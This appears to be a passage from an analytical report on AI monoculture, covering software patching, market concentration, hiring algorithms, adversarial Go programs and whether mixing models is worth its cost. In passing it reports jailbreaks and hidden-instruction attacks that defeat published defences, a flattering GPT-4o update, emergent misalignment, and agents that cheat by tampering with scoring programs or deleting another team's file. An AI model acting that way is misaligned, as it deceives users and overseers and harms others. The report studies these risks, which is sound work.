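On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. AI was by then helping people find flaws much faster, which made criminals more likely to find this one too. Fixing it took another 71 days. Developers gave the largest web hosts the fix before its public release on 21 October, but identifying details of the flaws leaked online about 23 hours before that release.

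Attackers had started even earlier. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's report of an attempt on one of its decoy servers on 17 October. *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes and millions by the following day. German and Dutch officials had not seen any succeed.

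By 24 October, an attack had worked on a researcher's decoy server. The next day, the security firm Dream found evidence that attackers had taken over 25 servers, some in a network affiliated with the US government. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) attributes the attack to a suspected China-linked group that had help from AI. The attack was serious for the victims, but it was far from a cascade.

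Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, thinks patching the biggest hosts first probably saved many servers. But he also points out that the flaws were hard to exploit, and that much of the internet was still vulnerable at the end of October.

Differences between servers were another reason for the escape. Luitjes (2026), a freelance developer who says he is no specialist in such attacks, found in *I want my Wednesday back* that an attacker had to know exactly which build of PHP a server ran and had to contend with its other traffic. He estimated that this could mean days of conspicuous attempts on a busy site. AndrewMohawk (2026), in *Picking apart PHP2Shell*, likewise found that taking control required details specific to each server. The servers shared a flaw, but no ready-made attack would work on all of them, much as Schneier had argued about computers running Windows.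 Nobody has measured how much of the escape was due to early repair and how much to these differences.

The danger still caused simultaneous losses, because banks and airlines in Japan took services offline as a precaution. PHP's developers also needed another round of repairs on 19 November, when they fixed 17 more flaws, seven of them critical. Bar (2026), in *phpAfterShell and Critical PHP RCE Vulnerabilities*, warned that the October measures didn't protect against all of them, though no attacks were known yet. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that one of the October fixes had been incomplete.

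### Making copies differ

The differences between PHP servers were mostly accidental, but developers can also create differences on purpose. Many attacks depend on knowing where a program keeps certain code or data in memory. Operating systems therefore often randomize the layout when a program starts, which changes the memory addresses but not what the program does.

Suppose there are 256 possible arrangements, and an attacker tries one guess on each of a million identical computers. The attacker breaks into about 3,900 of them, and the rest probably crash. Birman and Schneider point out that the method therefore turns many break-ins into outages, which doesn't help an air force that needs its computers to keep working. The method also fails if the attacker can discover the arrangement. Kovacs (2026), in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge*, reports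 that researchers had found a way around it for PHP2Shell within two days of the fix.

The direct equivalent for a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, is to shuffle the units within a layer of the network and rearrange their connections to match. This moves most of the numbers, but the model gives the same answers apart from tiny rounding differences. Shuffling might stop an attack that changes one particular number in memory, but it would not stop a malicious email that tricks the model into forwarding a password, because the email exploits how the model responds to text, which shuffling doesn't change. Birman and Schneider saw the same limit in ordinary software, where random changes to the code can't stop an attack that misuses a feature working as designed.

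To resist such tricks, copies would have to respond differently to the same text. Training a model several times from different random starting points would change its internals, but perhaps not its weaknesses, since attacks that alter an image can carry over even between different models. Varying each copy's instructions is easier, and Foster found that models often pick whichever option comes first, so small changes to a prompt can change a decision. But the developer would then have to check that every variant still does its job, and an attack that works on most variants would still affect almost as many copies.

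### Can a developer patch behaviour?

Restoring an earlier version works at least as well for a model as for ordinary software. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and encourage bad ideas. By the company's account, it finished the release on 25 April, changed the model's system prompt late on the 27th and began restoring the previous version on the 28th, which took about a day. Users didn't have to install anything because the model ran on OpenAI's computers.

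The episode also shows why behaviour is harder to check than code. CrowdStrike's customers could see at once that their computers had crashed, but the flattering model had passed OpenAI's automated tests and done well in trials with users, although a few expert testers had thought it seemed slightly off. Restoring an earlier version helps only if the flaw is new, so it would not help if every version of a model could be manipulated by instructions hidden in a web page.

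Giving a model new instructions is the quickest fix, but the model may not follow them, as Vaid's cheating agents showed. An instruction only makes the right response more likely, unlike a corrected line of code, which handles the same input the same way every time.

Developers can also add filters or train the model to resist known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions. The original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded against most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. The defences had blocked particular attacks without removing the underlying weakness.

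Newer models can be much more resistant, as Claude Opus 4.5 was in the agent-hijacking competition. But even at its 2.5 per cent failure rate, an attacker who made 28 independent attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. When many copies are in use, the attacker can spread those attempts across them.

Retraining can also change behaviour unintentionally. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and the model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions. The effect can also help developers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues reversed this kind of damage with a few hundred examples of good behaviour. Geer and colleagues had warned that patches to complex software create new flaws, but programmers can at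 least read the lines they have changed. Nobody can yet read a model's weights this way, so developers must rely on tests. The list-ending mistake that Li and colleagues (2026) passed from teacher to student often disappeared when the student always wrote its most likely next word, so a developer who tested only in that way could conclude that the mistake was fixed when users were still encountering it.

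Even a good repair reaches only the copies that someone updates. A company can replace a hosted model for all its users. The developers of a model with downloadable weights can publish a better version, but people who have built the old one into their own products have to replace it themselves, as with PHP.

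## Why users may still converge on one model

Users may all choose the same model despite attacks on popular models and large shared failures. They compare what each model does for them, and will converge on one if its advantages outweigh the harm from its being common, or if most of that harm falls on other people.

Suppose model A is worth $12 a year more to each user than model B, and attacks cost a user $10 multiplied by the share of people on the same model. If a share s of people use A, its lead over B is

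12 − 10s + 10(1 − s) = 22 − 20s.

A's lead over B falls from $22 when A is rare to $2 when everyone uses it. This is negative frequency dependence, but A still takes over because its lead stays positive. Each user then has a net gain of $2. The average gain would be highest, at $2.80, if only 80 per cent used A, but that split wouldn't last, because A's users would gain $4 while B's users would lose $2. People who switch to A consider the attacks they will suffer, but not the extra attacks they bring on A's existing users. If A's advantage were $7 instead of $12, its lead would reach zero when 85 per cent of users had A, and B would survive.

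When the harm falls on people who use neither model, it doesn't reduce A's lead at all.

### A better tool and worse hires

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses a model of hiring to show that a shared tool can lower the quality of decisions even if nobody attacks it and it never breaks down. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every customer. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its list.

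Their main result requires two conditions. The first is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list is worth more, on average, than the second choice on the same list. The firm that hires second then prefers an independent ranking to the one its rival has just used. The second condition is that this firm does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate, because the rival more often leaves a good candidate behind.

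If both conditions hold, then however good the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will choose regardless of what the other does. Both firms then use that algorithm, even though they would hire better people if both relied on humans.

Suppose, for example, that three candidates are worth 10, 1 and 0 to either firm. In the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. Let the factor be 2 for human evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm. Humans then rank the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm 60 per cent.

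| Firms' choices | Average value of hire, firm using a human | Average value of hire, firm using the algorithm | Total | Chance that neither firm hires the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use humans | 4.78 | – | 9.56 | 11.6% |
| One of each | 4.68 | 4.99 | 9.66 | 10.6% |
| Both use the algorithm | – | 4.74 | 9.48 | 12.4% |

If its rival uses a human evaluator, a firm raises its payoff from 4.78 to 4.99 by switching to the algorithm. If its rival already uses the algorithm, switching still raises the firm's payoff, from 4.68 to 4.74. The gain from switching shrinks from 0.21 to 0.06 as the algorithm spreads, but it stays positive, so both firms switch. Both then end up slightly worse off than when they used humans. When they share a ranking, a candidate wrongly placed last has no chance, whereas a second, independent ranking might have corrected the mistake. The firms' combined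 payoff is highest when they use different methods, but the firm with the human evaluator would then do better by switching.

In this example, the problem arises only within a narrow range of accuracy. If the algorithm puts the best candidate first less than about 59 per cent of the time, a firm whose rival uses it does better with a human evaluator, so both methods remain in use. Between 59 and 61 per cent, both firms adopt the algorithm and hire worse people than two human evaluators would have found. Above 61 per cent, both firms still adopt it but hire better people. A shared model that is far better than the alternatives can therefore raise the average quality of decisions despite the lost variety.

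The loss is also small in most of the published examples. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example with a loss of about 4 per cent, and another with three firms in which each firm's payoff drops from 0.552 to 0.551. The loss can be much larger if a bad hire costs a firm more than the person produces. Under some other models of ranking errors, the firm that hires second gains nothing from an independent ranking, or even does better with its rival's.

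Later theoretical work is fairly reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the total loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that firms sharing an algorithm can do much better if they account for competition over the same candidates instead of just following its recommendations.

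### Applicants rejected everywhere

Employers choose the screening software, but applicants bear much of the harm if it misjudges them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company whose software scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. Between December 2018 and December 2022, about 3.4 million people made 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The software recommended against 42 per cent of applications, and employers usually rejected those without further review.

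Among people who applied to four positions, the software turned down 10 per cent for all four. Among those who applied to ten, it turned down 4 per cent for all ten. If the decisions had been independent, with a 42 per cent rejection rate, the figures would have been about 3 per cent and 0.02 per cent. That comparison is rough, because people who send ten applications may choose positions that reject more applicants. But Bommasani and colleagues also repeated the comparison using each position's own rejection rate. For every number of applications, they found more people rejected from all their positions than would be expected if the decisions were independent.

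Few of these people were assessed by exactly the same model twice, although 42 models served more than one employer. More often, different models from the same vendor assessed the same evidence. The vendor kept an applicant's results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, so one bad session could count against someone at several employers.

Even unrelated evaluators may not make statistically independent decisions, however. Some applicants may suit few of the jobs they apply for and would be rejected repeatedly, just as unrelated models can all fail a hard question. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of applicants' quality. They compared their results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, applicants were rejected by every employer as often as independent decisions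 would predict. But the researchers had designed the applications to be equally appealing, so none of the candidates were weak. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a shared vendor from real differences between applicants.

The company also ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant received at least 52 recommendations. Under this shared screening, people who applied at random among the positions that similar applicants had tried would need to send 25 applications to reduce the risk of total rejection below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

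People disagree about how much this matters. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions the emphasis on who gets past the screening software rather than who gets hired. If the number of jobs is fixed, more varied screening lets more people through without increasing the number hired. But it could still change who goes without work, and for how long. The pymetrics records end with the software's recommendations, so they can't show how many people stayed unemployed.

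The harm to rejected applicants, whatever its size, gives an employer little reason to change vendor, because a company that fills its position loses nothing when an applicant it rejected is also rejected everywhere else.

### What popularity is worth to a user

Being common also has advantages, which can make frequency dependence positive. A developer that spends $1 billion training a model can recover the money by charging 100 million customers $10 each, but if it had only a million customers, it would have to charge them $1,000 each. Other software companies connect their products to the most widely used models first. Colleagues who use the same model can share instructions and tools. A popular model may also improve faster, because its developer can learn from more customers' ratings and corrections.

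These forces seem weaker among businesses that buy direct access to models for their own software. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, which analyses usage on OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure, found frequent turnover among the leading models and no model that dominated all uses. Models with openly available weights cost about 90 per cent less than closed models of the same intelligence, so the most popular model isn't necessarily the cheapest. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, describes the technical barriers to switching on OpenRouter as relatively low, because many models share one interface. A common interface removes much of the advantage a popular model gets from its connections to other software. However, OpenRouter probably attracts customers who are unusually willing to switch.

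In Arce's model of computer platforms, malware can offset the benefits of size, but only if the two platforms are close in size. Let r be the leader's number of users divided by its rival's, and let p and q be the chances that the leader and the rival stop an attack. Attackers are indifferent when r² = (1 − q)/(1 − p), but the rival keeps its users only if they would be better off there while the leader is under attack. At such times the leader is worth pr to a user and the rival is worth 1/r, so pr² has to be less than 1. The attackers' condition makes pr² equal to r² − (1 − q), which means that

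r² < 2 − q.

The leader can therefore have at most about 1.4 times as many users as its rival, or 59 per cent of the market. This limit rules out even the two-to-one split that the attackers' condition gives when the leader lets through a quarter as many attacks as its rival.

Arce cites market shares of about 91 per cent for Windows and 7.5 per cent for the Mac. Under the model's conditions, attacks on Windows can't explain how the Mac survived at that size. Another reason Arce mentions is that a small platform can serve a niche such as the arts or universities.

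### How concentrated the market is

Surveys by organisations that don't sell AI models show that ChatGPT is the clear leader among American adults, but far from the only service they use. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports which chatbots people ever use. In a poll for the research institute Epoch AI, Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 adults which services they had used in the past week.

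| Service | Ever use, February 2026 (Pew Research Center) | Used in the past week, March 2026 (Ipsos) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 31% |
| Gemini | 24% | 21% |
| Copilot | 17% | 11% |
| Meta AI | 14% | 8% |
| Grok | 8% | 5% |
| Claude | 6% | 3% |

These are percentages of all adults, and one person can appear in several rows. Some services come built into other products, so people may be unsure whether they have used them. In Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage (March 2026)* (2026), anyone who named such a service also had to say how they had reached it.

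ChatGPT makes up a little over a third of the services that people named in the weekly poll, but Kohli's simulations of savings advice used 80.5 per cent as the leading company's share of chatbot use. Counting use instead of users can make a market look much more concentrated, because someone who consults ChatGPT fifty times a week and Gemini once counts equally for both in a survey.

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that each week 34 per cent of people across six countries, including the United States, used a standalone generative AI system and 22 per cent used ChatGPT, about two-thirds as many. ChatGPT's share may be shrinking. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* (2026) cites estimates by the market-data company Sensor Tower that ChatGPT's share of global users fell below half in March 2026 and reached 46.4 per cent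 by the end of May.

These figures count brands, not models or deployed agents, and two brands can depend on one developer. For example, Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models, so some people who appear to use two systems may be using only one.

### A stable mix that leaves everyone worse off

If AI gets worse as more people use it, some people may keep doing the work themselves. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) analyses this possibility. Model collapse is the loss of accuracy and variety that can occur when developers train models on the output of earlier models. The analysis treats AI as a single type that competes with human work.

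People work in pairs, and each can do their share by hand, leave it to AI or do nothing. Work done by hand costs the worker c_h and is worth b/2 to each partner. AI costs less, c_a, but when a share x of people use it, its work is worth only (b − mx)/2 to each partner. The strength of model collapse is m. The lead of AI over human work is therefore

(c_h − c_a) − mx/2,

which falls in a straight line as AI spreads, like the Hawk's lead over the Dove. It reaches zero at x = 2(c_h − c_a)/m. A mix of human and AI work is stable when

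0 < 2(c_h − c_a) < m and 2c_h < b.

AI has to be cheaper than human work, its quality has to drop enough to cancel that saving before everyone uses it, and the task has to be worth doing by hand.

For example, suppose b = 4.5, c_h = 2, c_a = 1.5 and m = 2. Half the population ends up using AI, and the average payoff is 2.25. Without AI, everyone would earn 2.5. Baumann and colleagues prove that such a stable mix is always worse than having no AI. People who still do the work themselves have the same cost and produce the same work as before, but get less from partners who use AI. At the stable mix, AI users earn the same as people who don't use it, so everyone is worse off. A little AI use would have helped, because the average payoff peaks at 2.53 when one person in eight uses it, but imitation raises its use to half the population.

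If model collapse is weaker, AI can replace human work completely and still leave everyone worse off. In the same example, this happens when m is between 0.5 and 1. The drop in quality then outweighs the savings from AI, but each user bears too little of that drop to return to human work.

Baumann and colleagues' stability condition describes when a mix could last, but it does not establish that one exists. They did not estimate m for any real task. They also leave out improvements from better methods and data, which have so far raised AI's performance even as AI-written text has spread.

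The penalty for reducing variety also has to fall on the individuals who reduce it, or it won't deter them. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who learn a skill by copying the most skilled person they can find. Letting AI do most of the work improves the average result but reduces variety, so fewer people surpass the person they copied. After 18 generations, populations that used AI only for suggestions were more skilled than those that let it do most of the work. But when both kinds of user competed in one population, those who let AI do most of the work always won, because they kept the benefit of better average results while the loss of exceptional performers to learn from hurt everyone equally.

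### A few providers instead of many agents

All of these models treat the population as many separate decision-makers. Deployed AI agents may not fit that description, because one company can change the behaviour of millions of them at once. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats each AI provider as a single player. Each provider advises a known share of the people in a game. Those people all follow its instructions, and the provider tries to maximise their total payoff.

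In one of their examples, pairs of people play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets −2 if both cooperate and −4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −5. One provider advises 90 per cent of people and another advises 10 per cent. Under the replicator equation, cooperators would disappear, because a defector always does better. But the large provider's clients mostly meet one another, so it tells them all to cooperate. They average −2.3, compared with −4 if it told them all to defect. The small provider tells its clients to defect, and they average −0.4. Any single client of the large provider would do better by defecting, but if the provider told all of them to defect, they would lose the benefit of cooperating with one another.

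The worked Hawk-Dove game changes in the same way. Suppose one provider controls 90 per cent of the agents and another controls the rest. The small provider does best by making all its agents Hawks, which earn 3.3 each. The large provider does best by keeping all its agents Doves, which earn 1.8 each, because any Hawks it introduced would mostly injure one another or take prizes from its own Doves. The Hawk share therefore stays at 10 per cent, although under the replicator equation it would rise to 40 per cent. The usual invasion test fails here because it checks whether a single agent would gain by behaving differently, while each provider decides for all its agents together.

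A large share isn't always a disadvantage. In another game described by Shaki and colleagues, three people each choose one of two options and those in the majority split a prize, so the larger provider's clients always do better. In a third game, only groups of exactly four can win, and each client of a provider with a 40 per cent share does better than each client of one with 50 per cent. The result also depends on providers advising more than one side of an interaction. If one provider advises only buyers and another only sellers, the possible equilibrium outcomes are the same as if people chose for themselves.

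Repeated play allows many more outcomes, so the payoff table and the market shares no longer determine how aggressive or cooperative the population will be. Shaki and colleagues prove that patient providers can come close to any achievable set of payoffs that gives each provider more than the minimum the others could force on it. The providers must punish cheating without seeing which provider advised which client. In the proof, they take turns making test moves at random times. If people's actions then shift by more than the provider making the test move could have caused alone, another provider must have deviated too.

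Shaki and colleagues present this as a possible future rather than a description of current systems. Developers generally train models to help the individual user, and if a provider gives each client the advice that is best for that client alone, the result is the ordinary game among separate players. Their analysis also assumes fixed market shares. If users could switch, the large provider in the Hawk-Dove example would struggle to keep its agents playing Dove, because its customers would see the small provider's agents earning almost twice as much.

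## Keeping variety on purpose, and what it costs

If each user is better off with the most popular model, variety will last only where somebody gives something up to keep it. Programmers met a similar problem decades ago in genetic algorithms, which search for good designs by imitating natural selection. The program scores a set of candidate designs, copies the best ones with small changes, and repeats. Before long, nearly all the candidates are close copies of one design, and the program can no longer find a better but very different one.

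### Dividing a score by the number of copies

The standard remedy is fitness sharing, which David Goldberg and Jon Richardson published in 1987. The program divides each candidate's score by the number of candidates similar to it, counting itself. Suppose there are 30 candidates of two designs. Design A scores 12 and design B scores 6, so without sharing A takes over. With sharing, if there are 29 As and one B, each A gets 12/29, or about 0.41, while the B keeps its full 6 and spreads. The two designs are level when

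12 / (number of As) = 6 / (number of Bs),

which happens at 20 As and 10 Bs.

The program has created negative frequency dependence artificially. Design B is no better at its job when it is rare, and the average score before the division drops from 12 to 10. This hardly matters in a search, because the programmer keeps the best candidate at the end and discards the rest. But people use all the agents in a deployed population, so a third of users would get the design that scores 6.

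Sharing can also protect very poor candidates. A lone B that scored only 0.5 would still hold its place against 29 As. The method's results depend on how the programmer measures similarity. A program that compared corn hybrids by every trait except their cytoplasm would have classified the American crop of 1970 as varied.

### Charges and purchasing limits

For deployed models, the nearest equivalent is a charge on the popular one. In the earlier example of two models under attack, everyone chooses model A and gains $2 a year, but the average gain would peak at $2.80 if only 80 per cent chose A. Charging A's users $6 a year would hold its share at 80 per cent. If the government returned the money equally to everybody, the average gain would be $2.80.

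A purchasing limit, like the one Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems, is cruder. In this example, a 50 per cent limit on model A would cut the average gain to $1, half of what people get when everyone uses A. Only a limit above 60 per cent leaves people better off than no limit. To set the limit well, a regulator would need to know how much worse the second-best model is and how quickly the harm grows with market share. The second is largely guesswork for AI agents. The limit would also have to count models trained with the same recipe as one model.

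### Training against earlier opponents

Developers of game-playing programs have used variety differently, keeping it in training but releasing a single strong player. Many such programs learn by self-play, practising against their own latest version, which can trap them in a cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, if the current version always plays rock, the next one learns to play paper, the one after that scissors, and then rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but the program never improves. Training each new version against a mixture of all the earlier ones breaks the cycle, because once the mixture contains equal amounts of rock, paper and scissors, no fixed choice gains anything.

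DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned the strategy game StarCraft II, used an elaborate version of this idea called a league. Its main agents played against themselves and saved copies of earlier agents, with extra matches against those that still tended to beat them. The league also contained "exploiters", some trained only to find weaknesses in the current main agents and others to find weaknesses in the league as a whole. Exploiters didn't need to play well in general. Saved copies of them joined the pool of opponents, so the main agents had to keep defending against the strategies the exploiters had found. In 2019 AlphaStar was rated above 99.8 per cent of officially ranked human players.

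A league penalises habits that an opponent can learn to beat, so it may make a model less exploitable. But if everyone then uses that model, the population is as uniform as before, and an accident that affects one copy can still affect them all.

### How weak players beat the best Go programs

The board game Go shows why a single line of self-play may not be enough. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human. The opponent practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network while choosing moves. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, even though amateurs could beat it. It usually won by letting KataGo form a ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. Human experts learned to beat KataGo this way without a computer's help.

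The trick also worked on other superhuman Go programs, but its success depended on whether the attacker could adapt. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a new program on its own games, using a different kind of network, a vision transformer. The original attacker won only 2.5 per cent of games against it. After further training against the new program, a version of that attacker won 78 per cent, even though the new program was searching far more deeply. Tests that only replay old attacks on a new model, as the agent-hijacking competition did, may therefore greatly underestimate how much weakness two models share.

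Tseng and colleagues tested two defences besides the new network. For the first, KataGo's developers had started a small fraction of its practice games from positions with the ring trick. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a winning method and KataGo then trained against it. The table shows how often newly trained opponents won with some version of the ring trick. More search makes a program stronger, and KataGo needs only about 64 search steps per move to play at a superhuman level.

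| Program | Search steps per move | New opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more of them | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence worked against the attacks it had been designed for. The nine-round version usually beat all the earlier attackers, but a new opponent, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the defended program, won 81 per cent of games when the program searched for 512 steps. It won only 4 per cent when the program searched for 4,096 steps. Against the December 2023 network, another opponent found an unrelated trick and won 91 per cent of games at 512 steps.

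The nine rounds probably failed because the attackers were too similar. Each began as a copy of the one before it, and all used variations on the ring trick that a human would find about equally easy to handle. The attackers also took 18 times as much computing power as the defence, which limited how many the researchers could train. A league would need exploiters more varied than these.

KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness came from its type of network. The vision transformer was a different type and trained on its own games, but it had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is the self-play method that all these programs share. They call population methods such as AlphaStar's promising, but they didn't test any, and the newest network they attacked dates from May 2024. AlphaStar's ranking doesn't show whether its method prevents such weaknesses, because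 it measures performance against ordinary opponents, and KataGo had looked invincible by that measure.

### Several models from one set of data

A company that wants several models with different weaknesses may have only one set of data to train them on. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether models trained on the same data can fail together as rarely as models trained on separate data. Their work is purely mathematical and concerns yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan.

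Whether training more models helps depends on why a model makes a mistake. Suppose one applicant in a thousand belongs to a group of reliable borrowers with an unusual financial history, and the bank has data on 1,000 people. There is a 37 per cent chance that the data include nobody from the group. In that case every model may reject the whole group, however many the bank trains. Reducing the chance to 1 per cent would take data on about 4,600 people, and reducing it to 0.1 per cent would take about 6,900. Cohen and colleagues prove that in cases like this, nothing can substitute for the extra data.

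Other mistakes come from random choices made during training, and here training again on the same data can help. The proof needs a stable training method, one that would nearly always reach the same verdict on a given person from a different sample if its random choices stayed the same. Let ρ be the chance that the verdict changes, and q, which must be below a half, the chance that a single model gets that person wrong. For all but a fraction √ρ of possible datasets, the chance that k models trained on the same data all get the person wrong is then at most

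(2q + √ρ)^k.

With q at 10 per cent, ρ at 1 per cent and four models, this comes to 0.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single model. But the guarantee excludes up to 10 per cent of datasets, which is as large as the error it was meant to reduce. A smaller ρ would help, but the data needed grow roughly with 1/ρ² or faster. Cohen and colleagues conclude that it is usually more practical to give each model its own sample. Four models trained on separate samples would all fail on that person 0.01 per cent of the time, but they need four times the data.

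If the bank can't get more data, it can train two models on separate halves. Let n be the number of examples and d a measure of how complicated the possible rules are. The worst-case chance that both models are wrong shrinks in proportion to d/n. If the bank instead trains one model on all the data and uses it twice, that chance can shrink as slowly as (d/n) × log(n/d). Both results assume the data contain no errors and some available rule fits them perfectly. The single model is also a weak baseline, because it may pick any rule that fits the data. Better methods can reach d/n with one model, so the comparison doesn't show that two weaker models beat the best single one.

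These figures are unlikely to carry over directly to language models, which generate text and often share pretrained parts. Cohen and colleagues leave both complications to future work. The missing-borrowers example probably does carry over, because ten models can't correct one another's errors about something missing from all their training data.

### Mixed-model teams

A company can also run different models on the same task and combine their answers by vote. Even if the models make mistakes independently, this doesn't always beat using the best one. Suppose the best of three models is right 95 per cent of the time and the others 80 per cent. A majority vote is then right 94.4 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the best model alone. If the weaker two are right 85 per cent of the time, the vote is right 96.5 per cent of the time. Shared mistakes lower the vote's accuracy, and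 no voting rule can exceed the limit set by cases that every model gets wrong, known as the co-failure ceiling.

A team can also do worse than its members' average if bad behaviour spreads, as cheating did among Vaid's agents. In one experiment the effect persisted when the agents moved to a new problem with an empty shared record. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Adding a model that cheats more often could therefore make the others cheat more, although some models seem to resist. A company that wants independent opinions should probably hide the agents' work from one another until each has finished.

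### The price in cheating

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published test results that give a rough idea of the possible downside of variety. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). For example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

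OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. If a company divided its work equally among the five, about 25 per cent of runs would involve cheating, more than 30 times the rate for Astra alone. Fitness sharing that scored each model by its rate of honest runs would give the more honest models more work, but about 16 per cent of runs would still involve cheating.

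The difference is just as large if all five work on each task and one model cheating is enough to spoil the result. If they cheated independently at these rates, at least one would cheat on 84 per cent of tasks, compared with 4 per cent for five copies of Astra. The true figures could be lower, because models may tend to cheat on the same tasks.

In return, the company gets some protection against failures that stop every copy of a model at once. Suppose each model has a 1 per cent chance of such a failure each month, independently of the others. Mixing models reduces the average harm only if harm grows faster than the number of agents that stop. The last column of the table shows how harmful a complete stoppage would have to be for an equal mix to be better than Astra alone, if harm grows with the square of the number of agents that stop. The unit is the harm from a month in which every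 run involved cheating.

| Equal mix | Average cheating | Agents on any one model | Harm at which the mix becomes worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra alone | 0.8% | 100% | – |
| Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.5% | 50% | 3.3 |
| Astra, Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon | 4.3% | 33% | 5.3 |
| All five | 25.3% | 20% | 31 |

Adding a second model provides most of the protection and increases cheating by less than two percentage points. Going from three models to five increases cheating by 21 points and reduces the largest possible loss from one model's failure only from a third of the agents to a fifth, so the fourth and fifth models are hard to justify. For a hospital or a payment system, where a complete stoppage might be disastrous, two or three good models could easily be worth the extra cheating.

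A company could avoid most of this downside by running everything on Astra and keeping Fable 5.2 ready as a replacement. The average cheating rate would then stay at 0.8 per cent until Astra failed. This works for a failure that somebody notices quickly, such as an outage, but does little against an error that goes unnoticed for months or an attack that has already stolen customer records.

Another option is to set a minimum standard and seek variety only among the models that meet it. However, the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a strict standard might leave only two developers to choose from. The measurements are also too imprecise to separate models with similar rates. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, had the same 4.1 per cent rate as Fable 5.2, with an interval from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

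The best model also depends on the danger. According to Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best in Gray Swan's test of hidden instructions, with hijacking rates of 2.3 and 2.5 per cent across 15 attacks, compared with 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. But Faisal reports that the Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0 to 19.5 per cent of runs. A company might let a Gemini model read email from strangers and give the rest of the work to Astra. Using different models for different jobs can improve the average, but it doesn't protect against joint failure unless one model can take over the other's job.

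### Varied strategies from one safe model

If the only aim is varied behaviour, such as giving users different advice, copies of one model may be enough. To test how to get varied answers, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, gave 21 language models 60 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or writing help, and asked 15,000 people in five countries which kinds of answer they preferred. People's preferences differed widely, but in English all 21 models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41 per cent of human preferences. When the researchers took four separate answers from one model, on average only 15 per cent of the sets included an answer that reflected traditional values. Making the models' choice of words more random didn't reliably help.

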